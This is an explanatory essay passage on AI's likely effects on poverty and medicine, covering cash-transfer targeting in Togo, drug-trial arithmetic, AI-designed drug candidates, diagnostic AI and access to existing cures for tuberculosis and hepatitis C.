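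Reaching $3.00 a day does not make a family secure. About 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day, and the World Bank considers that a single shock could push most of them back into poverty. Ending extreme poverty is a much smaller goal than the age of abundance that Musk predicts.

### Using AI to find the people to pay

AI could lower the cost of cash transfers by making better guesses about who is poor. Togo tried this during the COVID pandemic, when its government wanted to send emergency cash to poor people but had no register of them. Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2022.

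1. The researchers used satellite images and survey data to find the 100 poorest of the country's cantons, or small districts.
2. They surveyed thousands of people by phone about how they lived, and matched the answers to records of how those people used their phones.
3. A machine-learning model learned which patterns of calls, texts and mobile money went with poverty. It then estimated the daily spending of other phone users in the country.
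4. People in the chosen cantons whose estimated spending was below $1.25 a day could sign up by phone and receive the money through it.

Aiken and colleagues compared the model with other ways the government could have chosen recipients, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas or people in certain occupations. The model wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the geographic options did. But it would have wrongly excluded 9% to 35% more than methods based on a full register of households, which Togo didn't have.

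A later result from Bangladesh matches the second comparison. The World Bank reports that a system based on phone data identified poor households there less accurately than traditional methods did. Phone data therefore seems most useful in an emergency or in a country with poor records. It also leaves out people without phones, who tend to be among the poorest, and people may change how they use their phones once they learn that phone use affects their payments.

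Even a moderate improvement in targeting would save a lot of money at a large scale. If better data cut the cost in those 23 countries from 5.5 times the shortfall to 4 times, the annual bill would fall from $170 billion to about $124 billion, though someone would still have to provide that money.

### The decision to share

Teaching English, forecasting rain and finding poor households are technical tasks that AI can already do in some places. Whether AI will make poor countries grow much faster is only partly a technical question, because growth also depends on power supplies, roads, honest government and peace. Closing the poverty gap with cash needs no new technology. Togo made its payments in 2020 with tools much weaker than today's, and AI would mainly make such payments cheaper.

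The obstacle to cash transfers is that the people who would pay live in different countries from the people who would receive the money. If the American government paid Musk's universal high income to Americans, it would do almost nothing for the extremely poor, because few of them live in the United States. The OECD's donor governments gave about $223 billion in aid of all kinds in 2023, and several have since made large cuts. Adding even the lower estimate of $318 billion to existing aid would require them to give more than twice what they gave in 2023.

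Recent history also gives little reason to expect that greater wealth will make them willing. According to the World Bank, the average person's consumption rose from $13 to $22 a day between 1990 and 2026, while the average extremely poor person's rose from $1.80 to $1.95. This comparison understates how much growth helped the poor, because the second figure excludes the well over a billion people who left extreme poverty. But they left mostly because their own countries' economies grew. The world became 70% richer per person but did not choose to make up the difference for those who remained, although doing so would have cost a small fraction of one per cent of its income.

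## Whether AI can cure disease

A government can lift a poor family above the poverty line by sending money, but it cannot buy a cure for Alzheimer's because nobody has found one. Researchers have to discover a treatment and then prove in patients that it works. AI has made discovery faster, but human trials take most of the time, and about nine in ten drugs that enter them fail.

### From an idea to a patient

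Once researchers have chosen a target, usually a protein, they need a molecule that acts on it and looks safe in cells and animals. Finding one normally takes 2.5 to 4 years, according to Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI. Formal safety tests in animals then take roughly another year.

*Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* describes the three phases of human testing. In Phase 1, doctors give rising doses to a few people, generally healthy volunteers, mainly to check safety. In Phase 2, they give the drug to a small group of patients to see whether it helps and at what dose. In Phase 3, they test the chosen dose in a larger group, sometimes thousands of patients. If the results are good, the company applies to a regulator, which often takes about a year to decide. If the regulator approves the drug, doctors can prescribe it as long as somebody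 pays for it and a clinic stocks it.

Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies and collects data on the industry. The median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), so development was slower in 2025 than in either of the previous two years, even as drug companies were adopting AI. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, blames longer trials, slow patient recruitment and longer gaps between trials. Some gaps have financial rather than scientific causes. In 2018 GSK reported that an experimental tuberculosis vaccine had roughly halved cases in a Phase 2 trial, but Phase 3 did not begin until 2024, after two charities had agreed to fund it.

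About half of all candidates pass Phase 1 and about 40% of the rest pass Phase 2. Roughly 58% of those that reach Phase 3 succeed there, and regulators approve about 90% of the drugs that companies then submit. Multiplying these rates gives the chance that a drug entering human trials will reach patients:

0.50 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.90 = 0.10

Earlier advances in research tools did little to improve these odds. *Need for NAMs* compares 60 estimates of the failure rate for drugs tested since 1963 and describes more than half a century of failure. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research also fell about 80-fold over six decades, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. In those decades, biologists learned to sequence genes and chemists learned to model molecules on computers. But regulators also began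 to demand more evidence, and new drugs had to improve on a growing stock of old ones, so the tools may have helped without reversing the trend.

### Where AI has helped so far

| Step | Usual result | With AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate molecule | 2.5 to 4 years | 12 to 18 months at Insilico |
| Phase 1 | About half pass | 75% to 90% pass |
| Phase 2 | About 40% pass | No clear change |
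| Phase 3 | About 58% pass | Too few drugs to tell |
| All human testing | Median of 10 years | No shortening visible across the industry |

The Phase 1 figures come from two small samples. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, of which 80% to 90% passed Phase 1. Roland found a 75% pass rate at small companies that IQVIA had verified were using AI, well above the rate at similar companies without AI. In both samples, AI-designed drugs did no better than others in Phase 2.

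*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a convincing explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs it and breaks it down. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that do well in these tests. Phase 2 tests a theory about the disease, and even a well-designed molecule will fail if its target matters less than researchers thought. Most of the programmes in IQVIA's sample used AI to design a molecule for a target already known to scientists. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether AI can choose better targets, the ability that would matter most for a disease like Alzheimer's.

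AI has also sped up paperwork. Constantin reported that Anthropic's founders told investors its models can cut the time to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". Saving a few months this way still leaves a company with nearly ten years of human testing.

### The arithmetic of faster discovery

Suppose a drug takes three years to discover, one year to test in animals and ten years to get through human trials and approval, or 14 years in all. If AI makes discovery ten times faster and nothing else changes, the total falls by 2.7 years, or 19%, to 11.3 years. Insilico's reported speed-up, from about three years to a little over one, would save about two years.

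Hassabis has suggested that AI could cut drug development from ten years to months or even weeks, according to Ramesh. That would require much faster trials too.

A higher success rate gives companies more approved drugs from the same number of trials, though it doesn't speed up a drug that was going to work anyway. It also shortens the wait for patients whose disease several candidates have already failed to treat. To see how much, suppose that one team tries one candidate after another, and that each failure adds five years to the wait.

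| | Years for a drug that works | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials | Average wait for a first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 14 | 10 | 59 years |
| Discovery ten times faster | 11.3 | 10 | 56 years |
| Also, 85% pass Phase 1 | 11.3 | 18 | 34 years |
| Also, 80% pass Phase 2 | 11.3 | 36 | 20 years |

Many teams work on common diseases at once, so real waits are much shorter than those in the last column. But the comparison still holds, and it suggests that better predictions of which drugs will work would help far more than faster chemistry. AI may already have delivered the Phase 1 improvement in the third row, but nobody has yet shown the Phase 2 improvement in the fourth.

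These figures also allow a rough test of Amodei's forecast that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. Companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025, according to Roland. If every candidate that entered trials had succeeded, instead of one in ten, there would have been nearly 800. So a tenfold increase in new drugs would require either that almost every candidate succeed or that many more enter trials. The number of new drugs is a poor measure of progress, since one cure can be worth more than fifty minor improvements, but a cure would still have to go through trials.

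His more recent deadline is harder to meet. A drug that enters human testing in December 2026 and takes the median ten years will win approval in December 2036, slightly too late for "less than a decade". To meet the deadline, either the drugs that will end cancer and Alzheimer's must already be in trials, or trials must become much faster.

### AI-designed drugs in late trials

No drug that AI discovered or designed had won full FDA approval by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Insilico's rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the clearest candidate to be the first. The disease scars the lungs and kills about half of patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

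Insilico used AI for both main steps in drug discovery. One program combined data on scarred tissue with scientific papers and patents to rank possible targets, and ranked a protein called TNIK near the top. Few researchers had considered TNIK as a target for this disease. Another program then generated molecules that might block the protein, and chemists made and tested the best ones.

In a Phase 2 trial, 71 Chinese patients took one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres among those on the highest single daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres among those on the placebo. Since the disease normally gets steadily worse, any improvement is encouraging. But each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety.

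The Phase 3 trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose on 9 September 2026 (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Insilico first gave the drug to a volunteer in 2021, so human testing would take eight or nine years in total, slightly less than the industry median.

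Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib is further ahead. In December 2025 the company reported that the drug had succeeded in two Phase 3 trials and said it planned to apply for approval. It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-designed drug, because its designers relied heavily on molecular physics simulations as well as machine learning, and they chose a target that another company's approved drug already hit. Other programmes have failed, as conventional ones often do. In 2025 the American company Recursion dropped an AI-discovered drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up did not confirm the early signs of benefit.

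Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of the drug company Vertex, was much more dismissive when responding to a claim that AI could cure 90% of diseases within seven years. Ramesh reports that Vertex evaluated about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 compounds, and that Leiden said none had independently produced a working drug. Rentosertib could soon be a counterexample, and zasocitinib arguably already is. But two or three successful drugs would show only that AI can help make medicines, which is a much smaller claim than that it could cure 90% of diseases.

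### Diagnosis in simulated cases

AI could help some patients sooner by diagnosing them correctly, because the right treatment may already exist. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. The system and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

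The result on emergency cases matters more to most patients, because a generalist would normally refer patients like those in the journal's puzzles to a specialist. Both gaps are too large to dismiss, but a simulation can supply any test result at once, whereas a real clinic may lack the scanner, or the patient may be unable to describe her symptoms. A correct diagnosis also helps only if it changes the treatment and the treatment works. In the Kenyan clinics where AI support improved doctors' decisions, a randomised trial found no detectable improvement in patients' recovery. Nobody has yet run a comparable trial of MAI-DxO.

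### Why mathematics moved first

AI made much faster progress in mathematics than in medicine in 2026. It proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central problem about the limits of efficient calculation. Both came in versions that the computer program Lean can check line by line, according to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

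Checking a mathematical proof requires no new observations. If an AI system proposes a false step, proof-checking software rejects it, and the system can try again immediately. If each check took one minute, a single computer could check more than 500,000 attempts in a year. A researcher who ran 12-week trials like rentosertib's one after another could finish four. This difference is an extreme example of Nelson's argument that know-how improves fastest where people can experiment cheaply and get a clear answer.

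Mahajan and Trefethen make the same contrast in explaining why the OpenAI Foundation pays for new biological datasets. They note that AI can already find hidden patterns in incomplete biological data, sometimes very efficiently, but they expect many of the remaining breakthroughs against disease to require more observations as well as better models. This view is notable because the foundation partly owns OpenAI and so has reason to present intelligence as the main thing missing.

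Some answers may lie in data that scientists already have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. An AI system that had read every paper might connect findings like this to their uses sooner, though it would need laboratory experiments to find out which connections were true.

### Amodei's case for faster biology

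Amodei accepts that biology needs data. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he uses the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. He argues that powerful AI would work as a "virtual biologist" that analyses existing data, plans experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents better ways to measure things.

He bases his argument for a tenfold speed-up on the history of major discoveries, such as CRISPR and the technology behind mRNA vaccines. He estimates that these come about once a year and together drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come years earlier, and some began as small projects that few colleagues took seriously. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another,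 many very able researchers could pursue them at once. He doubts that progress could become a hundred times faster, because some experiments must follow others and cells take time to grow.

This argument is reasonable, but it relies on successes. It leaves out the equally gifted scientists who spent decades on ideas that turned out to be wrong, so it may overstate how much talent alone determines the pace.

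The cancer trend cited in the essay also falls short of its forecast. Amodei writes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and would take almost 150 years to fall by 95%, his guess for what AI could achieve. Part of the decline came from people smoking less, which better laboratories can't speed up. Reaching 95% would therefore require treatments to improve well beyond the existing trend.

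### Can trials become faster?

Many medical researchers think slow trials rule out Amodei's timetable. Dave Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, called Amodei's vision appealing but unlikely, according to IT之家's *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症* (2026). Ricks said that scientists still have large gaps in their understanding of biology and that getting reliable evidence from randomised human trials still limits the pace. He expects AI to bring steady, gradual progress.

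Amodei replies that highly effective drugs need less testing. The average new cancer drug extends life by only a few months, and researchers need many patients to tell such a small benefit from chance. He also thinks AI could build better simulations and laboratory models, so companies would need fewer trials in people. In a later interview, he suggested that trials might take one year.

Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, objects that he has confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Tests in rats whose ovaries have been removed predict a drug's effects in women unusually well, and about 84% of Phase 3 trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Despite those odds, only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage trials, because proving that a drug prevents fractures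 takes 10,000 to 16,000 people, three to five years and $500 million to $1 billion.

A standard sample-size calculation shows how far Amodei's reply answers her. Suppose 2% of untreated patients break a hip within three years. A trial would need about 7,700 people to detect the effect of a drug that prevents 40% of these fractures, but only about 800 if the drug prevented all of them. With 800 people, researchers would still have to wait three years for enough fractures to occur in the untreated group. They could finish in one year by enrolling about 2,400, but they would not learn about side effects that appear later.

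Much better drugs could therefore make trials cheaper and somewhat faster, especially for diseases that kill or disable people quickly. If a drug kept most patients with advanced pancreatic cancer alive for a year, a trial would soon show that it worked. Drugs to prevent Alzheimer's are much harder to test, because the participants are still healthy. The AHEAD study, which began in 2020, treats people who have early signs of the disease in their brains but no symptoms, and follows each of them for about four years. Teslo expects that if AI improves drugs while trials stay slow, investors will favour diseases where trials give quick results even more than they do now.

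Surrogate endpoints shortened trials for blood cancers and could do the same for some of these diseases. Trials of osteoporosis drugs, for example, could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. AI could help find such measures in old trial data, but competing companies often own the data. Getting regulators to accept a measure can also be slow, and researchers spent 12 years trying to do so for bone density. Teslo also recommends Australia's rules for early trials, under which an ethics committee approves most studies and the researchers only have to notify the regulator. People in the industry say this lets trials start about twice as fast as in the United States. Faster early trials would give AI more of the human data it needs to predict which drugs will work.

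Amodei was more cautious after Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* quoted him as saying, "At this point, all we have are early results." He added that experiments and trials would still take time, though AI could speed them up substantially.

### Cures that already exist

Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record of putting inventions to use, because people generally get a drug once somebody has developed it. This is fairly accurate for insured patients in rich countries. Elsewhere, many people go untreated for tuberculosis and hepatitis C, even though doctors can already cure both.

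Tuberculosis killed about 1.2 million people in 2024, according to the World Health Organization, more than any other single infection. Doctors have been able to cure it since the 1950s. The standard treatment is a six-month course of pills that costs less than $100 and works for about 88% of patients who start it. But of the 10.7 million people who fell ill in 2024, health services diagnosed and reported only 8.3 million.

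Of every 100 people who fall ill, then, about 69 complete treatment successfully (78 × 0.88). If AI produced a perfect drug and nothing else changed, that figure would rise to 78. If health services kept the current drugs but found 95 of the 100 patients, it would rise to about 84. The calculation is rough, since some unreported patients get treatment from private doctors, but finding more patients would help at least as much as a better drug. AI already helps to find them. Since 2021, the World Health Organization's recommendations have allowed health workers to use software to read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, which is useful where there is no radiologist. A new vaccine would help even more, because it would protect people without anyone having to diagnose them first.

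Since 2013, drug companies have sold pills that cure more than 95% of patients with hepatitis C, a virus that damages the liver, in about three months. The first cost $84,000 a course in the United States. Generic manufacturers later sold similar treatment for about $60 in some poor countries, under licences from the patent holders. Yet the World Health Organization estimated that only about one in five infected people had received treatment by the end of 2022, and that the disease killed 242,000 people that year. Most infected people don't know they have the virus, because it can take decades to cause symptoms.

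AI might make future cures easier to deliver. Amodei suggests better planning of vaccination campaigns, and products that don't have to reach each patient, such as mosquitoes carrying a bacterium that stops them from spreading disease. These mosquitoes could pass the bacterium on to wild ones. He also worries that some people will refuse treatments that would help them, but he doesn't think it would be right to force them.

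Egypt once had one of the world's highest rates of hepatitis C, and it brought the disease under control without AI. Its government negotiated low prices for the drugs, had local companies make them, tested about 50 million people in 2018 and 2019, and treated more than four million. In the United States, a far richer country, only about a third of people diagnosed with hepatitis C between 2013 and 2021 had cleared the virus by 2022, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.
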